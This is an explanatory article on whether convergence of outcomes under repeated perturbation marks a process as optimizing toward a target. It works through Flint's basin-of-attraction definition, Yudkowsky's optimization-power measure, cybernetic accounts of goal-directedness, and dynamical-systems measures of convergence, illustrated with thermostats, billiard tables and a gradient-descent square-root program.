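# Convergence of outcomes under perturbation as a sign of targeted optimization

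## Background: having an effect and having a target

Convergence of outcomes under perturbation is a proposed sign that a process is steering toward a target. To test for it, someone disturbs the process many times in different ways, lets it run on its own after each disturbance, and compares where it ends up. If the outcomes gather in a small region, then on this proposal the process has a target. If they scatter, the process may still have very large effects, but it is not steering toward a target.

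The idea belongs mainly to agent foundations, a research area that looks for exact definitions of words such as "agent", "goal" and "optimization". It borrows most of its mathematics from dynamical systems theory, the study of how things change over time under fixed rules. The field has no agreed definition of optimization. *Defining optimization*, an undated wiki page by the research group Dovetail, reports that people feel they "know it when they see it" and have had trouble getting further. Dovetail wants a definition because it thinks the danger of powerful AI systems comes from their ability to optimize the world around them. The problem is not specific to AI, and ordinary physical objects can illustrate it.

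### Three disturbances

A thermostat set to 20 °C controls the heater in a room by switching it on and off. *Thermostat*, a sample model included with the NetLogo programming environment for simulations, presents the device as a common example of feedback control, in which a system adjusts its behaviour in response to the effects of its earlier behaviour. Suppose someone opens a window in winter and the room cools to 16 °C before they close it. The heater comes on, and an hour later the room is back at about 20 °C. A visitor who arrives then could not tell from the thermometer whether anyone had opened the window.

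The room's state space is the set of all configurations it can be in, roughly every combination of air temperature and heater setting. Its trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through from a given start, here the climb from 16 back to 20. A perturbation is a change to a system's state, surroundings or parts, after which the system runs by itself. Opening the window is a perturbation. The outcome variable is the quantity whose final value the experimenter compares across perturbations, here the temperature an hour later.

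The other two cases come from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), which did much to make perturbation central to this subject. If a satellite in orbit is nudged, it moves onto a slightly different orbit and tends neither to return to the old one nor to drift ever further from it. If someone moves one billiard ball a few inches while the balls are bouncing around the table, they will probably come to rest in a very different arrangement.

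So the disturbance dies away in the room, persists in the orbit and grows on the billiard table. A toy calculation shows how far apart these behaviours are. Start with a difference of one unit between a disturbed run and an undisturbed one, and let each time step multiply that difference by a constant. With a factor of one half, less than a thousandth of the difference remains after ten steps. With a factor of one, the whole difference remains. With a factor of two, it has grown to 1,024. (Real systems are less regular than this; the Lyapunov exponent, roughly speaking, averages the growth rate along a trajectory.)

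The heated room has an attractor, and the satellite does not. An attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from a surrounding region and stays near. For the room, it is the narrow band around 20 °C within which the heater cycles on and off. The basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the room reaches that band. The basin is wide but limited, and it excludes, for example, a room that is already on fire.

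Whether a system converges depends on the variable measured, the length of time and the range of disturbances. Billiard balls lose energy to friction and collisions, so their speed after five minutes will be zero whatever the disturbance, but their positions will differ. A nudge that alters the satellite's orbital period changes the size of its orbit by a fixed amount, but the satellite's position along the orbit falls further behind or runs further ahead with every lap. In a low orbit, air drag will eventually bring the satellite down whatever the nudge was. Flint's worked example treats the satellite as having no tendency to return, but a later passage lists a satellite in orbit as a limit cycle, a loop of states that attracts nearby trajectories. The worked example is correct for an ideal orbit without drag.

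### Counting how improbable the result was

The best-known older measure leaves disturbance out and looks at how unlikely the result was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, set it out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and some way of measuring the space of outcomes. In a finite space, counting will do. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that happened, divide by the total number of outcomes, and take the logarithm to base two of the reciprocal. For an outcome x in a finite set X, the optimization power in bits is

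OP(x) = −log₂( number of outcomes in X at least as good as x ÷ number of outcomes in X )

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (Matt MacDermott, 2023) gives an example in which there are eight possible outcomes and the second best happens. Two of the eight outcomes, or one quarter, are at least that good, so the score is 2 bits. The score rises by one bit each time the target halves in size, so the best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst would score 0.

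Simple counting treats the eight outcomes as equally likely in the absence of any optimization, which they seldom are. MacDermott therefore puts a default probability distribution in place of the count. It describes what one would expect if nobody acted, or if they took some default action:

OP(x) = −log₂( default probability of an outcome at least as good as x )

A score of 2 bits now means that the default chance of doing this well was one in four. This fits Yudkowsky's description of the number as a measure of how surprised an observer would be by the result if they assumed no optimization was happening. In the thermostat example, temperatures closer to 20 °C rank higher. If an unheated room has a one in 64 chance of being within half a degree of 20 °C on a January evening, a thermostat that brings the room just inside that range scores 6 bits. On a mild May evening, when the unheated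 room has an even chance of being in that range, the same thermostat scores 1 bit for the same result.

Another limit is that the measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, so the second best of three gets about 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. MacDermott looked at several ways of including utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is, and found none satisfactory. One obstacle is that the usual theory of utility leaves the scale and zero point of these numbers arbitrary, so a score that depends on either one reflects an arbitrary choice.

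A more serious difficulty is where the preference ordering comes from. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a coin flipped thirty times. Any particular string of heads and tails has a chance of about one in a billion, so anyone who declares afterwards that the string that came up was the preferred one can credit the coin with 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky answers that a supposed preference should let an observer describe or predict later events more briefly than they could without it. That requirement is sensible, but applying it takes more than the score for a single outcome.

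Even with an ordering fixed in advance, one good score is weak evidence of steering. A random draw from eight equally likely outcomes scores 3 bits one time in eight and averages about 1.1 bits.

The same essay already contains the perturbation idea, as the fourth of its ten remarks. Yudkowsky points out that if a coin always comes up heads, we can just say so, without adding that it wants to. Describing something as optimization is useful when disturbances make the intermediate steps hard to predict but a narrow final outcome remains easy to predict. Flint gave improbability a smaller role and made this side remark the main criterion, defining an optimizing system as a whole system that moves from a broad basin to a small target set despite perturbations.

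### Comparing the world with and without

The other older quantity is counterfactual impact, which is the distance between the value of an outcome variable Y with a process present and the value Y would have had without it. Measuring it requires no preference ordering, which looks like an advantage. It is also how people usually judge whether a medicine or a policy had an effect.

Having a large effect on an outcome doesn't show that something has that outcome as its target. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, supplied an example that Flint discusses at length. A person working to make money would make none without a liver, so the liver has a very large effect on their bank balance, but it would be absurd to conclude that the liver is working toward a high bank balance. In the discussion under Flint's essay, Filan added that a liver plausibly does optimize for something, since it keeps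 various conditions in the body steady, but income isn't one of them. A pay cut would show the difference, because the person may look for another job while the liver goes on as before.

Chaotic systems give a cleaner example, because in them the gap between impact and targeting can be arbitrarily large. Suppose somebody leans on a billiard table while the balls are moving and shifts one of them by a hair's width. If the balls then collide enough times, they come to rest in a very different arrangement from the one they would have reached without the push, so the push has a large impact.

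Suppose we repeat the game several thousand times, varying the starting positions by a millimetre or so and including the push in half of the runs. In almost any single run, the push makes a large difference to where the balls stop. But as a group, the final arrangements with the push look just like those without it. For example, a given ball stops near the left-hand cushion about as often in both groups. In symbols, let f(x) be the final arrangement that follows from starting position x, and let δ be the push. The distance between f(x + δ) and f(x) is large for nearly every x, yet as x varies over its small range, f(x + δ) and f(x) have almost the same distribution. The push changes which result occurs but barely changes the probability of each result, so it does not favour any outcome.

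Yudkowsky's measure does better here than impact does if we fix the ranking beforehand and average over many runs, because the games with the push then get the same average score as the games without it. But any change in the outcome counts as impact, whatever its direction.

Measuring impact can also miss real targets. A thermostat makes no difference on an evening when the room would have stayed at 20 °C anyway, and a lifeguard has no impact on a day when no swimmer gets into trouble. To find out what either is for, one has to perturb their situations. If a cold front comes through and the room still ends the evening at 20 °C, the thermostat's role becomes clear.

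An object that does nothing at all is at the opposite extreme. In the same discussion, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, gave the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If the rock is moved outside the box, nothing else happens in response. Flint agreed that the rock's degree of optimization is zero, since the set of states it ends in is as large as the set of states it could start from. A rock on a beach is much the same, because if someone moves it a metre along the sand, it stays there, tides aside.

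The table sets these cases side by side.

| Process and outcome variable | Effect of removing the process | Results after many different disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat on a cold evening; room temperature | Large | Gather near 20 °C |
| Thermostat on a mild evening; room temperature | Almost none | Gather near 20 °C, even if the weather turns cold |
| Hair's-width push on a billiard table; resting positions | Large | Scatter widely |
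| Rock on a beach; its position | Almost none | Stay about as far apart as the disturbances put them |

If we classify these cases by impact, the thermostat on a cold evening goes with the push, and the thermostat on a mild evening goes with the rock. Classifying them by convergence instead puts the two thermostats together and apart from everything else. This matches our intuition, which is most of the idea's initial appeal.

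### The thesis in two parts

The claim that convergence is a sign of targeting combines two claims, and either could be false while the other is true.

One claim is that targeting implies convergence. If a process is steering some outcome variable toward a target set, then disturbances within a reasonable range should leave the final value in that set or close to it. This claim lets an investigator conclude from scattered results that there was no target. The claim is doubtful if some goals have no final state for outcomes to converge on. A commenter on Flint's essay suggested the goal of travelling as fast as possible, for which a higher speed would always be better. Flint's money-maker has the same feature, because a bank balance has no upper limit.

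The other claim is that convergence implies targeting, meaning that if the final values gather in a small region, the process was steering toward that region. This allows an investigator to infer a target from the results. The region must be small, because otherwise one could list every arrangement in which billiard balls might stop, call the list a target set, and declare that the balls reach the target every time. When a commenter raised this objection, Flint replied that most systems don't tend to move toward any small set of states after a disturbance, and simply go off in a different direction.

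That reply deals with billiard tables but not with a cup of tea. Tea left in a room at 20 °C ends up at 20 °C, whether it started scalding or iced. An experimenter who saw only the final temperatures could not tell the cup from a thermostat. Dovetail accepts this consequence, holding that systems with attractors count as optimizers and that the more interesting ones are agents. Anyone who thinks a cooling cup has no target in any meaningful sense has to reject the second claim or add to it.

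## Optimizing systems defined by basins of attraction

The problem with the cup of tea predates agent foundations. For much of the twentieth century, biologists, engineers and philosophers tried to define what it means to have a goal without assuming that future events can cause present ones. Most of their definitions used some kind of convergence as the criterion, and several added a condition to exclude objects like the cup.

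### From feedback to attractors

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, reports that the project did not succeed, but that it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that act to close the gap between their current state and a goal. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, then made negative feedback the mark of purposeful behaviour. Signals from the goal reach the system while it is acting and restrain any output that would carry it past the goal. They contrast this with a machine that is set to strike a luminous object but gets no signals from the object on the way. Such a machine may well hit, but if a gust of wind pushes it off course, nothing brings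 it back.

Feedback is a mechanism that produces convergence. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy focused on the convergence itself, using the word equifinality for cases in which a system reaches the same final state from different initial states. One of his examples was the sea urchin, which can develop normally from a whole egg, half of a divided egg or two fused eggs.

Philosophers then tried to use these ideas to define goal-directedness. In the early 1950s, Richard Braithwaite defined it by plasticity, the ability to reach the same goal in different circumstances by different routes. Ernest Nagel's 1977 account, which drew on earlier work by Gerd Sommerhoff, had more parts. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains it with Nagel's example of how the body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%. The process shows plasticity because it reaches 90% from many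 starting points and along many paths. It also shows persistence because internal adjustments compensate for outside disturbances.

A marble in a bowl seems to have both properties, but Nagel did not want to say that it has a goal. So he adopted a further condition from Sommerhoff, called orthogonality, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. It is meant to exclude results of simple physical law, such as the marble coming to rest at the bottom. Roughly, it requires that the disturbance and the response to it could in principle take any combination of values. How much water a person has drunk doesn't by itself determine how fast the kidneys excrete it, and the body's organization is needed to match the two. The marble doesn't meet the condition, because its distance from the bottom determines the force pulling it back.

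The biologist Ernst Mayr rejected this approach. He thought a process in an organism has a goal because an evolved program, mainly a genetic one, guides it. He allowed that negative feedback often helps the process reach its endpoint despite perturbations, but held that it only improves precision. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, describe how he put the cooling of hot iron in a separate class, for processes that reach an end just by following the laws of nature. Nagel replied that a program also produces the knee reflex, which nobody thinks has a goal. He also argued that people can't see the program inside an organism, so they must judge goals by watching behaviour.

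Okasha rejects that last argument because how people recognize a goal is a separate question from what it means to have one. The same distinction applies to the perturbation test. Convergence could be good evidence that a system has a target even if Mayr was right that having a target consists in something other than convergence.

Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, collects the signs of goal-directedness that earlier writers had proposed: equifinality, plasticity, persistence, negative feedback and "concerted action". He argues that all of them can be explained by defining a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor of a dynamical system. This definition excludes cooling tea, which settles into equilibrium. Starting states in the same basin lead to the same attractor, which is equifinality. They can reach it along different trajectories, which is plasticity. If a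 perturbation moves the system to another point in the basin, it heads for the attractor again, which is persistence. The system compensates for such perturbations automatically, but not for those that push it out of the basin.

An attractor in this sense need not be a fixed place. *Goal-directedness*, an encyclopedia entry by Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, gives the example of a heat-seeking missile chasing a fast plane. Both keep moving, but the distance between them shrinks to zero. An attractor can also be temporary. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat an organism's goals as transient attractors in its sensing and movement.

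### Flint's definition

Flint reached a similar view through computer science. Flint begins *The ground of optimization* by asking what a program that solves an optimization problem has in common with a team of people building a house. Flint answers that each belongs to a system that tends to evolve toward a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. One reader said this recalled work from the 1950s, inspired by Wiener, that treated purposeful behaviour as robust convergence to a goal state.

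In the house example, Flint imagines the builders inside a closed chamber with food, lighting, a power source, materials, a blueprint and suitable incentives. Flint treats everything in the chamber as one system, without separating the builders as the optimizer from the bricks as what they optimize, because many systems can't be divided that way. Unlike Yudkowsky's measure, Flint's definition doesn't need a preference ordering, only a physical system and the way it changes.

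The basin of attraction contains every arrangement of able builders and usable materials that would lead to a house. It is broad but limited. If somebody scrambled the atoms in the chamber thoroughly enough, there would be no builders, and the contents would no longer tend toward a house or any other particular outcome. Flint says that a system "dies" when it leaves its basin.

The target set has to be small compared with the basin. In the chamber, it consists of the arrangements in which the materials form the house on the blueprint. This requirement rules out a bottle cap, which only keeps water where it already is. The universe is heading toward maximum entropy, in which matter is an almost uniform gas, but nearly all of its possible configurations are close to that state, so the target set would fill almost the entire basin. Flint therefore concludes that the universe is not an optimizing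 system, or is at most an extremely weak one.

Flint gives no threshold for how small the target set must be relative to the basin, and the comparison depends on how one describes the system. A commenter on the essay imagined adding dummy variables to a system's description that the system resets to zero at every step. Each extra variable enlarges the basin but not the target set, so even a trivial system can be made to look like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. The commenter suggested always using the simplest description, but expected observers with different ideas of simplicity to keep getting different answers.

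A system tends toward the target set if it evolves in that direction when left to run. The definition can't require this to continue forever, because the lights in the chamber will eventually go out, the house will decay, and after a very long time only gas will be left. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or saying that a system optimizes up to some time T. Dovetail similarly suggests in *Defining optimization* that optimization can be a temporary property of a trajectory. A harder problem, which a commenter noted, is that Flint doesn't define "evolving toward" the target set. The definition must either require the system to reach the set or include some measure of distance to tell whether it is getting closer.

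Finally, the tendency must persist despite perturbations along the way. If an intruder takes down some walls at night and moves the timber, the builders find it and rebuild the walls the next day. A system doesn't have to withstand every kind of disturbance, but Flint doesn't count the billiard table as an optimizing system because its final arrangement doesn't withstand any.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

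The definition covers things as different as a building team and a marble in a bowl, so Flint also proposes three ways to compare optimizing systems.

A system's robustness depends on how many kinds of perturbation it can withstand and how large they can be. A ball in a valley is robust to changes in its position and speed, but not to being reshaped into a cube, which would stay where it was, or to a wall built across the slope. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom leaves the target set unchanged, but the new system withstands more kinds of perturbation because the robot can lift the ball over the wall. Flint concludes that optimization comes in degrees and places the ball without the robot near the weak end, whereas Nagel added a condition to exclude the same object, his marble.

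Adding the robot makes the system more robust to walls but less robust to tiny faults. Changing one bit in the robot's memory may disable it, whereas it is hard to stop a ball from rolling downhill with a microscopic change. Ranking the systems with and without the robot by overall robustness therefore requires deciding how to weigh the two kinds of perturbation.

Duality is the extent to which a system can be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. The robot and the ball are easy to separate this way. Flint contrasts them with a tree in a region of soil and air 100 metres on each side. The target set consists of the arrangements in which the tree has reached its maximum size, and the basin includes even a seed in the ground. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape, but the tree still grows to full size. If someone cuts it down at the base, a new trunk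 can sprout.

Flint concludes that a tree does not divide into an engine that optimizes and an object that is optimized. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it is not something inside the 100-metre region that makes this tree grow upward. DNA seems a better candidate for the engine, since it stays the same throughout the tree's life and small changes to it can be disabling. But every cell has a copy, so damage to a few copies hardly matters, and DNA can do nothing without the machinery of the cell and the rest of the tree.

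Dual systems withstand disturbances to the object but not to the engine. A commenter objected to using this property to test whether a system contains an agent, because a well-built AI system would be the engine and yet might survive the loss of a server, corrupted data and even minor bugs in its own code. Flint agreed that duality is a poor measure of whether a system contains something like an AI. Present AI systems are brittle to such disturbances because of how people build them.

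A system is retargetable to the extent that a very small change can give it a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system. Flipping a sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley, overcoming obstacles as before. This microscopic change would lead to a large difference in outcome. No comparable change would make the ball on its own settle elsewhere. The tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the genes in all of its cells at once.

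These comparisons distinguish the thermostat from the cup of tea, but both still count as optimizing systems. Turning a dial changes the thermostat's target, while the tea's final temperature changes only if someone heats or cools the whole room. The thermostat can also maintain its target temperature with a window open, as long as its heater can keep up, whereas the tea's temperature falls with the room's.

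### Disturbing a square root

Flint's example from computing is a short program that finds the square root of two. It is simple enough to check by hand, and doing so shows why the basin picture is appealing and how easy it is to overestimate the size of a basin.

The program looks for the value of x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. The smallest possible value is zero, which occurs when x² = 2. The method is gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly works out the slope of a function at its current estimate and takes a small step downhill. Here the slope is 4x(x² − 2) and the step size is 0.001, so each pass through the loop replaces x with

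x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

At a starting estimate of 1, the slope is −4, and the first pass moves the estimate to 1.004. Later passes bring it closer to 1.41421. Near the root, if the estimate is off by a small amount e, the slope is about 16e, so the next error is about e − 0.016e, or 0.984e. The error therefore halves roughly every 43 passes. The program stops when the slope is within 10⁻⁸ of zero, which takes about 1,300 passes from a start of 1.

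Suppose that after 500 passes somebody uses a debugger, a tool for inspecting and changing a running program, to overwrite the estimate with 3. This changes all the later slopes, and the program finishes after roughly 1,800 passes instead of 1,300, but it still gives the square root of two. As Flint points out, this is unusual for software. Overwriting an important variable in most running programs crashes them or makes their output wrong.

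The claim that perturbed and unperturbed runs agree to the last bit was too strong, as Flint conceded when a commenter asked about the final digit. With the stopping rule above, a run that approaches from below can stop about a billionth short of one that approaches from above. This discrepancy is minor, but the problem with the basin's size is more serious. *The ground of optimization* allows any number as the initial estimate and counts every number the computer can represent as part of the basin, but the arithmetic contradicts this.

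| Starting estimate | After one pass | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004 | √2, about 1.414 |
| 0 | 0 | Stops at once and gives 0 |
| −1 | −1.004 | −√2 |
| 20 | −11.84 | −√2 |
| 21.5 | −18.08 | √2 |
| 25 | −37.3 | Runs off to infinity |

A start of −1 leads to the negative root, where the function has a second minimum because (−√2)² is also 2. At 0 the slope is exactly zero, so the program stops immediately, although even a tiny push in either direction would send the estimate to one of the roots. At 20 the slope is so steep that the first step overshoots zero and lands at about −11.8, and the estimate then settles at −√2. At 25 the first step overshoots to −37.3, which is further from zero than the start. The next two steps take the estimate to about 170 and then about −19,500. By the seventh pass the numbers are too big for Python, the language Flint uses, and the program stops with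 an error.

The boundary lies where a step takes x to −x. This happens when x² = 502, so x is about 22.4. Any start between −22.4 and 22.4 ends at one of the two roots, apart from isolated values such as 0, and any start further out escapes. The basin of the positive root is mostly the interval from 0 to about 15.9, with some narrow bands elsewhere, one of which contains 21.5. A smaller step size would widen the region that leads to a root. With a step size of 0.0001, the boundary moves out to about 70.7, but the program needs about ten times as many passes.

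The program still satisfies Flint's definition if the basin is the region inside 22.4 and the target set contains both roots. Flint explicitly allows target sets with several members, such as the full-grown shapes of the tree. But an experimenter who had tried only starts between 1 and 15 would have seen perfect convergence and no sign of the other root or of the crash at 25.

The same few lines of code also illustrate the three dimensions. The program is robust to many changes to its estimate, but raising the step size above 0.125 makes the error near the root grow with each pass. The estimate is the object of optimization and the rest of the code is the engine, so the program is highly dual. It is also easy to retarget, since changing the 2 to a 3 in the line that calculates the slope makes it converge just as reliably on the square root of three.

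### Is the perturbation clause redundant?

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, reviewed the essay on the forum where it appeared. One of her objections is that the last clause of the definition is redundant. If the system reaches the target set from every state in the basin, and a perturbation leaves it somewhere in the basin, it will still reach the target set. Overwriting the estimate with 3 after 500 passes is no different from starting the program at 3.

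This is correct for a single perturbation, or for a few with enough time between them. It holds even for damage to the machinery, because Flint counts the engine as part of the system, so a broken robot is just another configuration of the whole. But it doesn't cover disturbances that keep coming, like those a real thermostat faces all winter. If something adds 0.001 to the estimate on every pass, each nudge leaves the estimate well inside the basin. But the estimate settles about 0.06 above the root, where the downhill step and the nudge cancel out, and the program never meets its stopping condition. Under constant disturbance, the result depends on how strongly the system pulls back as well as on the extent of its basin.

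The clause is also useful in practice. Nobody can list in advance every state in the basin of a tree or a building site, so we have to find the basin by disturbing the system and watching what happens.

Kosoy also says that Flint's optimizing systems are simply systems with attractors, which mathematicians have studied for a long time. Flint calls the two concepts very close, but had not found out whether the theory covers systems that settle in some dimensions and not in others. Kosoy answers that it does, and that this case is completely standard. The attractor is then a submanifold, a lower-dimensional surface within the state space. For example, a ball in a long level trough always ends up on the floor of the trough, but it can come to rest anywhere along the length.

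If the definition isn't new, its value has to come from its applications. Kosoy thinks those fall short, partly because an agent must also be able to learn. The lack of novelty is less of a problem for the perturbation test, which is better off relying on well-understood mathematics than needing new mathematics.

### Target sets or degrees of preference

Kosoy also thinks that a target set is too crude for describing agents, because a state is either in the set or outside it, whereas agents usually value states to different degrees. She would use a utility function, which gives each state a number for how good it is. Principia Cybernetica Web had earlier described a goal as a set of acceptable states, such as a body temperature between about 35 and 40 °C, or more generally as a gradient that makes some states preferable to others.

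Flint had already answered this suggestion when commenters raised it soon after the essay appeared. If an ordering of states replaces the target set, it is no longer clear what robustness means. It might mean that the system keeps moving to better states despite perturbations, but then every system would qualify, because one can always make up an ordering in which whatever the system does counts as an improvement. Flint considered allowing only orderings with a short description, which is close to Yudkowsky's answer to the coin-flip problem, but found that option "quite dicey".

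During the exchange, Flint moved toward thinking that a version with an ordering was possible if it came with a measure of the degree of optimization. The measure would have to be zero when all states are equally good, and very low when the supposed preference is just for more entropy, since every closed system satisfies that preference. It also could not depend on how sharply the utility function peaks, because a goal such as going ever faster has no peak. Flint asked whether anyone knew of a suitable measure.

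The target-set and graded-preference versions differ less than the dispute suggests. A target set is a utility function with only two values, and choosing a cutoff turns a graded preference into a target set containing every state above it. Experimenters should fix the cutoff before looking at the results. Goals with no upper limit remain a problem for any cutoff.

### Optimizers that take no time

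John Wentworth, another researcher in agent foundations, raised the more basic objection that Flint's definition requires time, since there must be an earlier state outside the target set and a later state inside it. An ordinary optimization problem, such as finding the x for which f(x) is largest, doesn't involve time, and some methods for solving one never improve a guess. Wentworth's example is a program that differentiates a function symbolically and then uses algebra to find where the slope is zero. For (x − 3)², it gets a slope of 2x − 6, sets that to zero and returns 3. It never has a current estimate that someone could push away from the answer. He also gives the example of a system that tests many options in parallel and picks the best.

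Flint asked whether the only trouble was that one can't tell from a single moment whether optimization is going on. The discussion then turned to methods that look like one-shot solutions but contain repeated steps. The quadratic formula, for example, contains a square root, which a computer may well calculate by successive improvement. Wentworth replied that this loop solves a subproblem. Its target is the right square root, while the user wants the solution to the whole equation, and the steps around the loop may not correct any errors. He thought that a lot of reasoning works this way, and warned that aligning the parts of an AI system that solve subproblems might therefore not align the whole system.

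Wentworth's program clearly fails the perturbation test. If someone changes the 6 to an 8 halfway through, the program returns 4, and nothing corrects it. If the program is nonetheless aiming at the minimum, it is a counterexample to the claim that targeting implies convergence. One could defend the claim by widening the system to include a programmer who checks the answers and reruns the program when one is wrong. That larger system does converge, but mostly because of the programmer. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow would have classed the program on its own with their machine that gets no signals from the luminous object, which can also reach its target but can't correct an error along the way.

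## Measures of convergence and divergence

In perturbation experiments, outcomes seldom coincide exactly or scatter completely, so experimenters need to measure the degree of convergence. Dynamical systems theory offers many measures. In *Resilience of dynamical systems*, Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo (2021) divide them into measures of how quickly a system returns after a disturbance and measures of how large a disturbance it can undergo and still return. A system can score well on one kind of measure and badly on the other.

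A very simple system is enough to compare the main candidates. A quantity x starts at zero. At every step the system multiplies x by a constant a and adds fresh random noise with mean 0 and variance 1:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + noise

With a = 0.5, a deviation halves at each step. With a = 1, it persists and x follows a random walk. With a = 1.5, it grows by half at each step.

### Gain along one direction

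The simplest measure compares two runs. If x is the undisturbed run and x′ the disturbed one, the gain after T steps is

gain = |x′(T) − x(T)| ÷ |x′(0) − x(0)|

In the example, the gain is aᵀ for a push of any size, so with a = 1.5 it is about 58 after ten steps. This holds only if both runs receive the same noise, which is easy to arrange on a computer by reusing the random numbers. With separate noise, two runs at a = 0.5 typically end up about 1.6 apart even if they started at the same point, so the calculation mixes the effect of the noise with that of the push.

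The experimenter has to choose the starting state, the direction and size of the push, and the time at which to compare. In a linear system with one variable, only the time affects the gain. The other choices matter a great deal in Flint's square-root program. Starting estimates of 15.8 and 15.82 both lead to the positive root, so the gain is close to zero. Starting estimates of 15.8 and 16 lead to opposite roots, so the difference grows from 0.2 to about 2.83, a gain of about 14.

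### Singular values

In a system with many variables, the gain may depend on the direction of the push. For small pushes, the Jacobian gives the gain in every direction. It is a matrix, or table of numbers, that shows how much each final variable changes per unit of change in each starting variable.

All small pushes of one fixed size form a sphere around the starting state, and the Jacobian J maps this sphere to an ellipsoid. The singular values of J, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, equal the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes divided by the sphere's radius. Each is therefore the gain along one of a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the greatest gain that any small push can produce.

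To see why one needs more than one direction, add a variable y that halves at each step but also feeds into x. Leave out the noise, which cancels when both runs share it:

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 4 y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t)

The singular values for one step are about 4.06 and 0.06. A push of one unit to y alone shifts x by 4 after one step, and the shift is still 4 after two. It then falls to 3, 2 and 1.25 over the next three steps, and is about 0.08 by the tenth. The system recovers from the push, but someone who compared the runs after two steps would conclude that it amplifies disturbances.

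*Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) gives two measures for this kind of temporary growth. Reactivity is the fastest rate at which any small deviation initially grows. Maximal amplification is the largest gain over all directions and all later times. For the pair of equations above, it is about 4.06, reached at the first step.

A weakness of singular values is that, unlike the gain of a single variable, they depend on units. If x and y are both lengths in metres and we switch y to decimetres, the coefficient 4 becomes 0.4 and the largest singular value drops to about 0.74. Now no push grows, even temporarily, although the system hasn't changed. Morr and colleagues use ordinary straight-line distance, but note that a weighted distance may suit systems whose variables are of different kinds. Choosing the weights means deciding how much of a deviation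 in one variable counts as equal to a deviation in another.

### Lyapunov exponents

A Lyapunov exponent turns the gain into an average rate:

λ = (1/T) × ln(gain), for a vanishingly small push and T growing without limit

In the noisy example, λ equals ln a, which is about −0.69 per step for a = 0.5, zero for a = 1 and 0.41 for a = 1.5. A system with several variables has one exponent per variable, and the largest determines whether a typical small deviation eventually shrinks or grows. Krakovská and colleagues explain that the sign separates stable from unstable trajectories and the absolute value gives the speed of shrinkage or growth. When the largest exponent is negative, the characteristic return time is −1/λ. For a = 0.5 this is about 1.4 steps, the time in which a deviation shrinks to 37% of its original size.

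Averaging over an unlimited time removes the need to choose a stopping time. It also removes the dependence on units, because the logarithm of a constant factor, divided by T, goes to zero as T grows. But the average also discards temporary growth. In the system with x and y, both exponents are −0.69, the same as if y had no influence on x.

The exponent still depends on the trajectory. In the square-root program it is about −0.016 per pass at either root and about +0.008 at zero, the unstable point between them. The exponent describes only the effect of vanishingly small pushes, so the −0.016 doesn't measure how far someone could move the estimate before it ended up at the other root. Trajectories can also stay within a bounded region when the exponent is positive, as they all do in the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection.

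### Variance and entropy of the outcomes

Instead of comparing runs in pairs, an experimenter can start many runs from different states and measure how spread out they are at the end. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the usual choice. If the starting values in the example have variance V(0), then after T steps

V(T) = a²ᵀ V(0) + (1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a²⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾)

The first term is what remains of the initial spread, and the sum in brackets comes from the noise. The table gives the variance after ten steps.

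| Starting values | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exactly zero | 1.33 | 10 | 2,659 |
| Variance 1 | 1.33 | 11 | 5,985 |
| Variance 100 | 1.33 | 110 | 335,185 |

When every run starts at zero, the variance rises in all three systems, because noise spreads the runs out from a single point. If convergence were defined as a fall in variance, even a = 0.5 would then count as diverging. With a starting variance of 100, the same system reduces the variance by a factor of 75. The experimental design therefore has to specify the range of starting states, which must be wide compared with the spread that noise alone produces. The a = 0.5 column is constant, meaning that the final variance doesn't depend on the initial one, and this distinguishes the system from the other two better than a fall in variance does.

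Variance is also a poor measure of convergence when there is more than one endpoint. If many runs of the square-root program start from estimates spread evenly between −2 and 2, the variance of those estimates is 1.33. Half of the runs finish at √2 and half at −√2, which raises the variance to 2 even though every run has converged on one of two points.

Entropy does better here. Divide the range of possible outcomes into cells, let p be the fraction of runs in each cell, and calculate

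H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which cell a run is in. With cells 0.1 wide, the starting estimates have an entropy of about 5.3 bits and the final ones 1 bit, because all that remains to be found out is which root the run reached. The cell width is another choice that affects both numbers. The noisy linear example needs no cells if the starting values and the noise follow a bell curve, because the change in entropy is then ½ log₂(V(T) ÷ V(0)). With a starting variance of 100, entropy falls by 3.1 bits for a = 0.5 and rises by 5.9 bits for a = 1.5.

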